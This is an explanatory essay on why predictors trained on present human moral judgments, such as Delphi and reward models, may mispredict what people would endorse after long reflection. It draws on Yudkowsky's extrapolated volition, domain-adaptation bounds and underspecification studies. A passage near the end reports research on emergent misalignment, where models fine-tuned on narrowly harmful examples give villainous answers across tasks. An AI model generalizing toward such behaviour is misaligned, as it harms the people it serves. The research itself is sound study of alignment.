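# Why models trained on present human judgments may mispredict what people would endorse after long reflection

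## What the predictor is trained on and what it is asked to predict

Several proposals for guiding very capable AI systems would have the system act on what people would want after long, well-informed reflection, which may differ from what they ask for now. Nobody has data on how such reflection turns out, because nobody has done it. A developer building such a system with present methods would have to train a model on judgments people have already made, then use it to estimate judgments they have not made and may never make. The model could match today's judgments almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about those people would reach after reflection.

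A *present endorsement* is a judgment people give with the information, time and concepts they have now. A *reflective endorsement* is the judgment the same people would give after long reflection.

### Why aim at reflection

The best-known proposal is from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which introduces it with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has done what Fred said without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. A person's *extrapolated volition* is what that person would want if they were better informed, thought more clearly and had more time. For humanity as a whole, the definition begins "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and people's extrapolated wishes count only to the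 extent that they agree with one another.

Better information is only one of the things that can change what a person wants. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, lists three and gives an example of each. The first is added knowledge. If a friend asks for orange juice but the refrigerator holds only lemonade, you bring lemonade. The second is added argument. Someone set on revenge against the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. The third is added self-knowledge. A campaigner against green shoes who is convinced of acting from pure goodness might drop the campaign after seeing a printout of the bitterness behind it.

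Yudkowsky argued against simply writing down good principles for an AI to follow, because the people writing them would get some of them wrong and a powerful enough system would then make the mistake permanent. Slavery once seemed normal to people living with it, and some common practice of today may look as bad to our descendants. Arbital gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to optimize for glorious deaths in battle. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the same worry in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that we may not know what we truly want or what is in our interest. He called the general strategy for dealing with this problem *indirect normativity*. Instead of specifying what we value, we "specify a way to specify what we value", as the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 14* put it.

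That second specification has to include a *reflection procedure*, which sets out who reflects, for how long, with what information and under what safeguards. According to Arbital, a developer cannot tell the machine to compute what is right, because the word "right" does not give the machine a question it can compute. Asking what civilization will think in a thousand years would not work either, because the AI's own actions would affect the answer, and people might by then have accidentally put themselves in a state of bliss while modifying their brains.

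Nobody can carry out the long reflection. Yudkowsky imagines asking a second Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, what code a safe AI should have. A crash course would take years, and different possible futures of the same Fred would write different programs. For humanity as a whole, the process would involve billions of people, who would also have to talk to one another. Yudkowsky notes that people have no "little display built into the back of your neck" that shows their volition, so the AI has to infer it from what it has, which may be only an approximate model of a mind. His 2004 essay calls the step from that model to a volition "something complicated" and does not explain it further. With the methods of the 2020s, the obvious candidate for that step is a model fitted to human judgments.

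### What goes in and what comes out

Here, a *predictor* is a learned model that takes a described situation and estimates whether people would endorse it. Researchers have built such models for present endorsement, and the best documented is Delphi. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a system for predicting the moral judgments of US participants. Delphi classifies "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad. It classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

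Delphi's labels are 1.7 million judgments by crowdworkers, most of them educated, white and American. About 1.5 million come from one earlier dataset of everyday situations, Social Chemistry. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025), which uses that dataset and a similar one, gives an example of the format. The situation is reminding a coworker who crashed into my car to pay for the repair, the rule of thumb is that if you crash into someone's car you should pay, and the judgment is "You should."

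Direct verdicts are not the only possible labels. Companies that train chatbots rely heavily on comparisons, in which a rater sees two responses and picks the better one. A *reward model* turns such picks into a score $r$ for each response, commonly by assuming that the probability of a rater preferring $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

so that a bigger difference in score means a more lopsided preference. Survey answers would also serve. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, cite World Values Survey results in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say that taking a bribe on duty is never justifiable. They read this as a sensible adaptation to bad institutions, and a predictor fitted to those answers would learn the adaptation along with everything else. Finally, there are the moral judgments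 scattered through ordinary text, which language models absorb without anyone labelling anything. GPT-4, a 2023 model, matched Delphi's crowdworkers 79.5% of the time with no examples to go on.

Whatever the labels, the model is trained by *supervised learning*, which means fitting a function to pairs of inputs and answers. The model starts with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. For each situation in the dataset, it outputs a verdict, and a formula called the loss measures how far that verdict is from the label. The training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to lower the loss. The procedure does not depend on why the raters judged as they did, or on whether they would stand by their judgments next year.

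People disagree, so the predictor's output is best read as an estimate. However, models do not always reproduce that disagreement. According to the review in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), larger language models closely follow the aggregate human preference in dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online study of whom a self-driving car should spare, but they give nearly all-or-nothing answers where human responses are graded.

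### What a good test score covers

Suppose a parent records which dinners a six-year-old likes and fits a model to a year of these records. The *training distribution* is the range of dinners recorded and how often each appears: a lot of pasta, some fish, and occasionally olives. To test the model, the parent hides one dinner in ten during training and checks the predictions on those. A good score on this *held-out test* means the model will probably do well on more dinners from the same kitchen. If the family then goes to Korea, kimchi is *out of distribution*, and the score from home gives little guidance about it. The distribution can also shift without any new dishes. If the child grows up and likes olives at thirty, the right answer for olives has changed because the *labelling rule*, the function from situations to verdicts, has changed.

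Delphi's headline figure, 92.8% agreement with crowdworkers, comes from a held-out test, so it measures agreement on new situations like those in the dataset, judged by people like those who labeled it. The figure also depends on the number of verdict categories. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), a study of Delphi's moral principles, reports 80.4% when the categories are good, discretionary and bad, and 94.5% when good and discretionary are combined.

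Developers of reward models already test for the first kind of departure. *ResponseRank* (2025) scores its models on 2,000 held-out comparisons and then on a separate benchmark with different material. Accuracy can drop a lot even when the models only have to predict people's present tastes. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that varies the style people want while holding correctness fixed, the best of 24 reward models picked the preferred response 69.97% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) concludes from earlier work that high accuracy on familiar comparisons does not guarantee good behavior once a system optimizes against the reward model. All of these tests use answers that people can supply today, but there is no test set for what people would endorse after long reflection.

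### The gap in symbols

Write $x$ for a described situation and $f(x)$ for the predictor's output. Let $e_0(x)$ be the present endorsement, say the share of people who approve of $x$ now, and $e^*(x)$ the reflective endorsement under some chosen reflection procedure. Training on $n$ labelled situations looks for the $f$ that makes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, e_0(x_i)\big)$$

as small as possible, where $\ell$ is the loss. What the developer wants is for $f(x)$ to be close to $e^*(x)$. But $e^*$ does not occur in the formula, and no training example carries a value of it. Nor does any held-out example, so the test score estimates the distance from $f$ to $e_0$ and is silent about the rest. (Error bounds for learning under changed conditions need a further term for the difference between the two labelling rules, and present labels cannot supply it.)

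If training went perfectly, $f(x) = e_0(x)$ would hold everywhere, and the error against the real target would be exactly $|e_0(x) - e^*(x)|$. In Fred's case, a model fitted to his requests outputs "box A", which agrees with him every time and gives him the empty box every time. A model that output "box B" would score zero against his requests. The fitted model does not misread Fred, so predicting his requests more accurately would not fix the error. Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy when trained on a thousandth of its examples, fewer than two thousand judgments, and 93.2% when trained on all of them, but all of that improvement was in predicting $e_0$.

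The two functions presumably agree in a great many situations. For example, it is hard to imagine reflection leading people to approve of helping a friend spread fake news. But a developer cannot tell by inspecting the data which labels people would still endorse after reflection. If they would not endorse a label, there are three possible causes.

The hunter-gatherer Fred has no judgment about what code an AI should run, so for that $x$ there is no $e_0(x)$ for the predictor to learn from. Yudkowsky points out that Fred still wouldn't want an AI to tile the solar system with paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is. Fred's existing wishes therefore apply to some situations he has never considered, but the predictor has to guess which ones.

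More reasoning may change people's judgments even about familiar situations. People have always judged revenge, for example, and a dataset could hold a million verdicts on it. If an hour of honest argument would change many of those verdicts, then $e^*(x)$ differs from $e_0(x)$ at a point the training data cover densely, and a held-out test would not reveal the difference.

**New concepts.** In Yudkowsky's example, Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody, then learns that no such beings exist. Yudkowsky supposes that Fred would still wish to be free of hatred. That seems right, but that conclusion requires deciding which part of the old wish was the important one. Fred's earlier judgments don't include that decision, because he had no reason to separate the parts. He no longer uses the description $x$, and what replaces it may depend on the path his reflection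 takes.

More quick verdicts would help with situations that people can understand but nobody has judged yet. They would not help where people would change their answer only after longer thought, or where raters lack the words to describe the case properly.

Yudkowsky foresaw that extrapolation might go badly. He used *spread* for cases where a volition becomes unpredictable and *distance* for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person whose volition it is. Your actual decision, which is roughly what a label records, is at "ground zero" on the distance scale. When spread and self-contradiction grow too large, his AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or shuts down, instead of guessing. An ordinary predictor does not do this unless someone builds it in. Delphi is designed to answer whatever the user types, and its public version had received more than four million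 queries, according to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021).

### Writers who reject the target

Not everyone thinks $e^*$ is worth predicting. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to support human flourishing in immediate, practical ways chosen by many different communities, and do not assume that flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. Kazeev and Phan object that extrapolated volition is "volitional all the way down", meaning that the standard of correctness is still what humanity would want and that a developer must solve the whole extrapolation problem to apply it. They would rather hold AI to accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness, which people can already check against outside benchmarks.

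Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) defend the doubt about a single endpoint more fully in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing...*. They argue that some disagreements persist even with more education, information and time to think, and that alignment research should plan for them to be permanent. If they are right, $e^*$ needs a subscript for each person or community, so the predictor has many targets instead of one, and no labels for any of them. Kazeev and Phan's alternative avoids the problem of missing labels, but it leaves most questions of value to be settled some other way. Kazeev and Phan grant that it borrows from the proposal they reject, since accuracy and competence are already part of "if we knew more, thought faster".

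## Why accuracy on present judgments does not limit the error after reflection

A predictor that matches 98% of people's present judgments might match 98%, 85%, or half of the judgments they would endorse after long reflection. The figure depends on how many of their present judgments people would reverse and on how the predictor extends the training labels to new situations.

### Verdicts that reflection reverses

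Suppose people give yes-or-no verdicts on 1,000 familiar situations, and reflection would reverse 150 of those verdicts, a share $r$ of 15%. This figure is invented, since nobody knows the real one. Suppose also that the predictor gets 20 of the 1,000 present verdicts wrong, a share $e$ of 2%. In most of the 150 situations, the predictor reproduces a verdict that people would take back, so it is wrong about the reflective verdict. But if it has the present verdict wrong and reflection reverses that verdict, the predictor is right by accident, because there are only two possible answers.

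So the error on reflective verdicts depends on how much the mistakes and the reversals overlap. If all 20 mistakes fall among the 150 reversals, the predictor is wrong in 130 situations. If none of them do, it is wrong in 170. Write $b$ for the share of situations where both happen. The error is then $r + e - 2b$, and since $b$ cannot be less than zero or more than the smaller of $r$ and $e$,

$$|r - e| \;\le\; \text{error on reflective verdicts} \;\le\; r + e.$$

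With $r$ fixed at 15%, the range looks like this:

| Error on present verdicts | Lowest possible error on reflective ones | Error if mistakes and reversals are unrelated | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 29% | 35% |
| 10% | 5% | 22% | 25% |
| 2% | 13% | 16.4% | 17% |
| 0% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

More training on present labels moves a predictor down the table, towards 15% and not towards zero.

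As a predictor's error on present verdicts approaches zero, its lowest possible error on reflective verdicts rises. A predictor that misses 20% of present verdicts could be wrong about only 5% of reflective ones, if three quarters of its mistakes were on verdicts people would later withdraw and they withdrew no others. If a model trained on the judgments of a slaveholding society still labelled slavery wrong, it would lose marks on every held-out test, and further training would remove that label.

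*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that the best reward models agree with annotators' preferences 94% of the time on one benchmark and 84% on another, so realistic values of $e$ are 6% and 16%. If mistakes and reversals are unrelated, cutting $e$ by ten points, from 16% to 6%, lowers the error on reflective verdicts by seven points, from 26.2% to 19.2%. If reflection reversed half of all verdicts, the same cut would not lower that error at all. The same inequality holds for graded verdicts, with the average distance between $e_0$ and $e^*$ in place of $r$.

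### Several predictors that fit the same labels

Even if reflection would reverse almost none of the labels, the predictor can still go wrong on new situations, because many different functions fit the same labels (*underdetermination*). Suppose two predictors fit the labels equally well but give opposite verdicts on a share $d$ of new situations. Wherever they disagree, one of them is wrong, so their error rates on new situations add up to at least $d$, and at least one of them has an error rate of $d/2$ or more. The developer cannot use the labels to choose between them.

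In everyday life, an act that the affected person has agreed to usually leaves them no worse off, and an act that leaves them no worse off is usually one they have agreed to. Suppose these two features coincide in 9,900 of 10,000 training situations. One predictor approves whenever the person agreed, and the other approves whenever the person is no worse off. In the remaining 100 situations, such as when someone agrees to a ruinous loan or a stranger drags someone out of the path of a bus without asking, suppose the raters side with agreement half the time and with welfare the other half. Both predictors then match the raters' judgments in 99.5% of situations.

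Later the system is used in situations where the two features are independent and each is present half the time, perhaps because software has become very good at getting people to agree to things. The predictors now disagree in half of all situations, so $d$ is 50% and at least one of them is wrong in at least a quarter of situations. Suppose people would side with welfare every time after reflection, which would have reversed only 50 of the 10,000 training labels. Then the welfare predictor makes no mistakes and the agreement predictor is wrong half the time.

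A developer who knew that the model needed to separate agreement from welfare could collect more labels for the unusual situations where the two differ. But a real dataset has thousands of correlated features, and nobody knows which pairs will later stop being correlated.

The problem gets worse when a system searches for actions that the predictor scores highly, because the search tends to find situations where the features no longer occur together. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious feature that raters happened to reward. If the relationship between the two changes after deployment, optimizing the reward can favor outputs that score high on the spurious feature but low on acceptability. In the paper's two-point example, training a system on such a reward lowers the share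 of acceptable outputs, even though the reward looked predictive on the preference data.

### Underspecification in practice

Machine-learning researchers have found this problem in much more ordinary settings. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance. Its simplest example is a simulated epidemic. The standard model has a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period $D$. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, so early data determine only that difference. For example, $\beta = 0.2$ with $D = 10$ days and $\beta = 1.1$ with $D = 1$ day both give growth of about 10% a day. But at the peak, about 15% of the population is infected in the first epidemic and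 about 0.4% in the second. In the simulations, the forecast depended on the initial value of $D$ used in fitting.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in real genetic data. Many genetic variants almost always occur together, so a predictor can use any one of a cluster and perform about equally well. They built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye, each using different variants from the clusters. All did about equally well on British participants in a large medical database, but their performance on non-British participants varied far more. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.135, so picking the predictor with the best British score would hardly have helped to find one that did well on non-British participants.

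Retraining cannot expose a different kind of failure, a defect that every copy of a model shares. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they think are cancerous. The marks did predict the diagnosis in the training images, so any model trained to score well would use them. Verdicts that people would reverse after reflection are like the ink, because a model scores better by reproducing them. If a developer trains fifty copies of a predictor, the copies may disagree about unfamiliar situations, which is a useful sign of underdetermination. But all fifty will reproduce the verdicts that people would take back, so their agreement on these is no evidence that $r$ is small.

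Underspecification persists in newer models. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same preferences with the same settings, and the models gave widely varying scores to one answer about who created Superman. Some of that spread may be harmless, because training on comparisons fixes only the differences between scores, and adding a constant to every score leaves those differences unchanged.

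The results in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) are harder to explain away. Yang and Park built a small artificial world of 5,175 cities and trained 278 small language models on statements about the cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements never included the cities' coordinates. The runs differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values and the order of the data. They then trained each model on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that each joined a pair of cities. In the training examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test mixed cities from both groups.

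On new examples like those in training, the median model was right 89% of the time. On the mixed examples, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Models that never did well on the mixed examples were as accurate on the familiar kind as models that did. Loss during the original training was also a poor predictor of generalization. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, only two were among the 15 that generalized well, about what a random draw would give. These are tiny models in a made-up world, but Yang and Park could tell which ones generalized well because the mixed examples, unlike questions about reflective endorsement, have known answers.

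### A bound on the error

How bad can the error on new cases get? The standard result is from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They have in mind problems like a spam filter trained on one group's email and then used by somebody else. The *source* is the set of cases with labels and the *target* is the set where the filter has to work. Here the source is the labelled situations with their present verdicts, and the target is whatever situations the system will face, with their reflective verdicts. For any predictor $h$ that the learning method could produce,

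$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S, T) + \lambda,$$

plus a small term for having only finite samples.

The left side is the error on the target. The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is what a held-out test estimates.

The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S, T)$ measures how different the source and target situations are, ignoring their labels. It is twice the largest change, from source to target, in how often two predictors disagree, over all pairs of predictors the method could produce. The agreement and welfare predictors disagreed in 1% of the training situations and 50% of the later ones, a change of 49 percentage points.

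The joint error $\lambda$ concerns the labels. It is the smallest sum of source error and target error among all the predictors the method could produce. It is large when no single predictor does well on both.

The proof compares $h$ with the best joint predictor, $h^*$. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on the target. That rate is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus half the divergence. If they disagree on a source case, at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

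Both earlier examples are special cases of this bound. When reflection reverses verdicts and the situations stay the same, the divergence is zero. Every predictor must then get either the present or the reflective verdict wrong in each of the 15% of situations where they differ. A predictor that fits the present labels perfectly makes no other errors, so $\lambda$ is 15%. With a source error of 2%, the bound is 17%, the same ceiling as before. In the agreement and welfare example, suppose these are the only two predictors available and all verdicts, present and reflective, follow welfare. The agreement predictor has a source error of 1%, half the divergence is 49%, and $\lambda$ is zero. The bound is therefore 50%, which equals the agreement predictor's actual error after reflection.

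Situations that nobody has judged increase the divergence. Reasoning stronger than any behind the labels changes verdicts on familiar situations, which increases the joint error. New concepts can increase both. They also violate the bound's assumption that source and target situations have the same kind of description. If a concept splits during reflection (Stuart Armstrong calls this splintering), someone has to translate the old descriptions into the new ones, and the bound has no term for translation errors.

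More present labels do not reduce the error that arises when judgments change after reflection. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) splits a related bound into the error from learning from a finite sample, the drift in the labelling rule and the shift in the inputs. The number of training examples appears only in the first term, so going from a million present labels to a billion could leave the other two unchanged.

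### What a developer can estimate

Estimating the divergence requires situations from the target but no labels for them. Ben-David and colleagues show how to do this by training a classifier to tell source cases from target cases. If the classifier cannot tell them apart, the estimated divergence is small. A developer with a list of the decisions an AI system will face could make this estimate today, without knowing how people would judge those decisions after reflection. However, reflection may also change which situations people face and how they would describe them, and nobody has a sample of those situations or descriptions.

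The joint error, by contrast, cannot be estimated from any number of unlabelled situations, because its definition includes the error on reflective verdicts. Ben-David and colleagues write that the difference between the two labelling rules is something "we expect to be small". That seems right for spam, since people mostly agree on what spam is, but it is in doubt for present and reflective judgments. The problem is common in more ordinary settings too. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022) notes that most of the assumptions researchers use to justify this kind of transfer cannot be tested in practice.

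The error can be small even when the bound is large. A modern neural network can represent an enormous variety of functions, usually including two that agree on almost all the training situations and disagree on almost all the new ones. Half the divergence is then close to 100%, so the bound allows any error rate. A predictor trained on present verdicts could still get 99% of reflective ones right.

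*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that if a reward model's expected error is low enough, the system trained on it will not fall far short of the best possible behavior. But the error must be measured against the true reward, which here would be what people would endorse after long reflection.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that without target labels, no learning algorithm can guarantee success unless both the divergence and the joint error are small, even if it uses the unlabelled target situations. In one of the paper's constructions, situations are placed at numbered positions along a line. All the training situations are at odd positions and have the label "no". The new situations are at the even positions in between. Under one labelling rule the even positions are also "no", and under another they are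 all "yes". Both rules fit every training label, and the algorithm receives the same data either way. Whatever predictor it returns, the error rates on the new situations under the two rules add up to 100%, so under one of them it is wrong at least half the time. This is the $d/2$ inequality with $d$ at its maximum.

In that construction, the labelling rule never changes between training and use. So accuracy on present judgments does not guarantee a limit on the error after reflection, even if, as people sometimes argue in defense of a predictor, what is right in a given situation stays the same and only our knowledge of it changes.

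### Whether pretraining picks the right predictor

An obvious objection is that the example of odd and even positions is artificial. Real learning methods do not choose at random among the functions that fit the data. Each has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to favor some fitting functions over others, such as simpler ones. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that any learner, human or machine, needs such a bias because the data are always consistent with many solutions, and that pretrained networks can have quite different biases from networks trained from scratch. A large language model has already been trained on moral philosophy, court judgments and the memoirs of people who changed their minds, so the function that extends our judgments the way we would on reflection might be one of the easiest for it to find.

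*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and larger pretraining datasets tended to improve accuracy out of distribution. The city experiment shows how this could work. When Yang and Park gave their models the true coordinates of each city, accuracy on the mixed examples rose from 17% to 90%, even though the training data for the task contained no mixed examples. Giving each city consistent but wrong coordinates had no effect. So the right internal representation can let a model generalize correctly from limited labels, and broad pretraining may give a model the right representation of human values.

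But the studies of larger models looked at changes in the inputs. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, none of the calibration work it reviews examines a change in the labels, which is what happens when people change their minds.

Larger models may also depend less on the random seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the word predictions of models that differed only in their seed. Late in training, larger models became more alike again, while smaller ones never did. This weakens the argument from underdetermination, since $d$ is small when copies agree. But even copies that agree perfectly, with a $d$ of zero, could all share the same error. Agreement was also weaker for infrequent words than for frequent ones, which is a concern if the questions that matter most are ones people seldom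 discuss.

Different pretraining also gives reward models different biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on two families of language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. They scored every entry in each model's vocabulary as a reply to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. One Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love". A Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave them to variants of "Freedom". Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based models tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based models to words about relationships.

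Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. With roughly 100,000 or more, the gap mostly closed, but models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. In a related result, *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favor text written by their own base model, whatever preference data they trained on.

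So labels can override the base model's leanings if there are enough of them and they are relevant to the question. On questions that present judgments don't cover, those leanings determine the predictions. Anyone who relies on pretraining to select the right predictor has to specify which model's pretraining they mean, because if Llama and Gemma lean in opposite directions on love and freedom, at most one of them can match what people would endorse after reflection.

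So far, developers have not been able to predict these biases reliably enough to choose a good one. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* studies language models trained on narrowly harmful examples, which often start giving villainous answers to unrelated questions. The researchers managed to train models that behaved badly only on the kind of task in the examples, but the general solution, behaving badly across tasks, was more stable and more efficient. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an online summary of the work, models trained to the narrow solution went back to the general one when training continued without the extra penalty that had kept them narrow. The bias was strong and consistent, yet experts in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict the result.

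If a general notion of villainy is easy for a model to pick up from a few examples, a general notion of good judgment might be easy too. But nobody can yet tell from a model's design whether it is. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has complained that the implicit prior of a neural network is not one we would choose, and *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) says that researchers still cannot compare the biases of different architectures precisely, except by trying them out. Developers therefore match methods to data largely by trial and error. That works well when the trials have known outcomes, as they do in image recognition or in an artificial world of cities.

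An inductive bias determines which of the functions that fit the labels a model learns, so even a perfect one would solve only the problem of underdetermination. If reflection reverses 15% of verdicts on familiar situations, the right function does not fit the labels, and training pushes the model away from it. A pretrained model may well be able to predict fairly well what people would think after long reflection, as well as what they say now, but training it on present verdicts rewards only predictions of what they say now.

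## Moral situations that present judgments do not cover

For some moral situations, there are no present human judgments to train a model on. For example, nobody has yet had to decide whether to delete a person who runs as software, so a model asked to predict that decision will give an answer even though no dataset records what people decided.

A neural network turns each description of a situation into a long list of numbers, and its verdict depends only on that list. During training, situations that call for the same verdict tend to end up with similar lists. The network then gives a new situation roughly the same verdict as training situations with similar lists. This works as long as the features that made the training situations alike are still the ones that matter.

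### Deleting one of two copies

Suppose Mira is a digital person, a mind running as a computer program. An operator copies her, so two programs are now running with the same memories, and each believes it is Mira. One second later, the operator deletes one of them. Has the operator done something terrible, or nothing much?

In practically every killing that people have judged, three things happened together. A body stopped working. A stream of memory ended, leaving nobody who remembered that life from the inside. And no one could undo it. Write $b$, $m$ and $i$ for these features, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent, and suppose a very simple predictor scores an act as

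$$\text{score} = w_b\, b + w_m\, m + w_i\, i.$$

Suppose raters score killings at −9 and harmless acts at 0. Every training example has either all three features (the body, memory and irreversibility) or none, so the labels require only that the three weights add up to −9. A model fits the labels perfectly if it puts the whole −9 on any one feature, or −3 on each.

When the operator deletes one Mira, a running body stops (if a program counts as a body), but the other Mira remembers everything and the operator can copy her again. So $b$ is 1 and the other two variables are 0. The predictor with all its weight on the body outputs −9, the same as for murder. The predictors with all their weight on memory or on irreversibility output 0.

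If training starts with all three weights at zero and adjusts them in the usual small steps, it changes all three equally and ends at −3 each. The predictor would then rate deleting a copy a third as bad as murder. That figure depends on how the developer happened to encode the features rather than on any moral argument. If a stopped body appears in the data as 2 instead of 1, the same training rates deleting a copy at −6. A real network has far more features and learns them for itself, so its result is harder to predict, but the labels support it no better.

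Small changes to the story separate the features in other ways. The table shows what each of the three rules implies. All three fit the human cases equally well.

| What happens | Wrong to stop a running body | Wrong to leave nobody awake who remembers the life | Wrong to do what nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary killing | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| One of two copies deleted a second after copying | Wrong | Acceptable | Acceptable |
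| One of two copies deleted after a week apart, with no saved file | Wrong | Acceptable | Wrong |
| The only copy stopped and stored, with no plan to restart it | Wrong | Wrong | Acceptable |

As with agreement and welfare, the labels cannot settle which rule is right.

Some human cases resemble these. A patient under sedation may talk to the surgeon for an hour and remember none of it, and we don't say that somebody died. This seems to support the memory rule for the copies that spent a week apart, but the patient goes home afterwards, unlike the deleted Mira. Killing one of two identical twins is murder, which seems to support the body rule, but twins have never shared a memory. Each comparison matches Mira's case in some ways but not others, and a predictor has to weight the matches somehow.

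How the case is described also matters. "The operator deleted the redundant instance" and "the operator killed one of two identical women" could both describe what happened to Mira, but a network may well connect them with quite different parts of its training. In ordinary text, for example, people delete duplicates when they tidy up their photographs.

### Delphi and its critics

The crowdworkers behind Delphi judged nothing like Mira's case, but the system does handle new combinations of familiar things. Jiang and colleagues claim that it generalizes strongly to novel situations, and it scores 92.8% on held-out examples, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a 2020 language model that had no training on the judgments. Some of its answers draw fine distinctions. It labels throwing a metal ball dangerous and throwing a meatball rude, and it rates killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, but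 not exploding a nuclear bomb to save one. In all of these examples, though, the parts keep their ordinary meaning. A nuclear bomb, for example, kills a great many people whatever the reason for setting it off.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi is inconsistent and has pervasive biases, and they place it within a larger scheme from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls thought ethics needs "work from both ends": we sometimes change a theory to fit common moral opinion, and sometimes reject a common opinion because it conflicts with justice. Delphi does the first half, collecting opinions. In situations where there are no opinions to collect, any guidance would have to come from the other half.

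Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, think that training models to make ethical judgments is misconceived, and call such models "unsafe at any accuracy". They argue that a model like Delphi can be a good guide to moral situations in general only if its training situations are representative of all the situations that call for moral judgment. They do not see how anyone could say what a representative sample would look like, let alone show that Delphi's dataset is one. Three of the five datasets behind it draw largely or entirely on "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their quarrels. Talat and colleagues argue that such a model can at most reproduce the judgments of one population at one time.

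They also found that many of the labels do not record moral judgments. Delphi says "you shouldn't" about drinking coffee for both Mormons and pregnant women, presumably reflecting a religious rule in the first case and a health concern in the second. Mixing these kinds of judgment may do little harm in everyday use. It matters more in new situations, where religious rules, medical advice and moral objections may no longer agree, because a network that has learned one general sense of "you shouldn't" cannot separate them.

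The point about sampling does not depend on any particular view of what ethics is. It applies less strongly to large language models, which are trained on text from far more than one forum, but nobody can define a representative sample for them either.

### Tests on new cases

More labels of the same kind may add little to a model's ability to judge new moral situations. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to name the moral value at stake in a situation. Kicking a kid out of his own birthday party and hiding weed smoking from one's mom both count as violations of authority, though the sentences describing them have almost nothing in common. Increasing the number of training examples from 1,000 to 210,000 did not improve accuracy on new situations in one dataset and improved it only slightly in another. When the task was to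 tell positive film reviews from negative ones, accuracy kept rising towards 100%. The paper concludes that the model gets a new moral situation right mainly when the training data contain a similar one. This is weak evidence about current models, because BERT is tiny by present standards and disputable labels may partly explain the limited accuracy.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared how six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, handled familiar and unfamiliar material. In the first experiment, the models and members of the public responded to 12 short moral stories from published datasets. The researchers kept the best human response to each story, and 590 raters compared responses in pairs without having to agree with the verdicts. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any of five measures, such as spotting the morally relevant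 features or noticing what further information would help. GPT-4o had the largest lead in spotting relevant features, equivalent to raters preferring its answer about 58% of the time.

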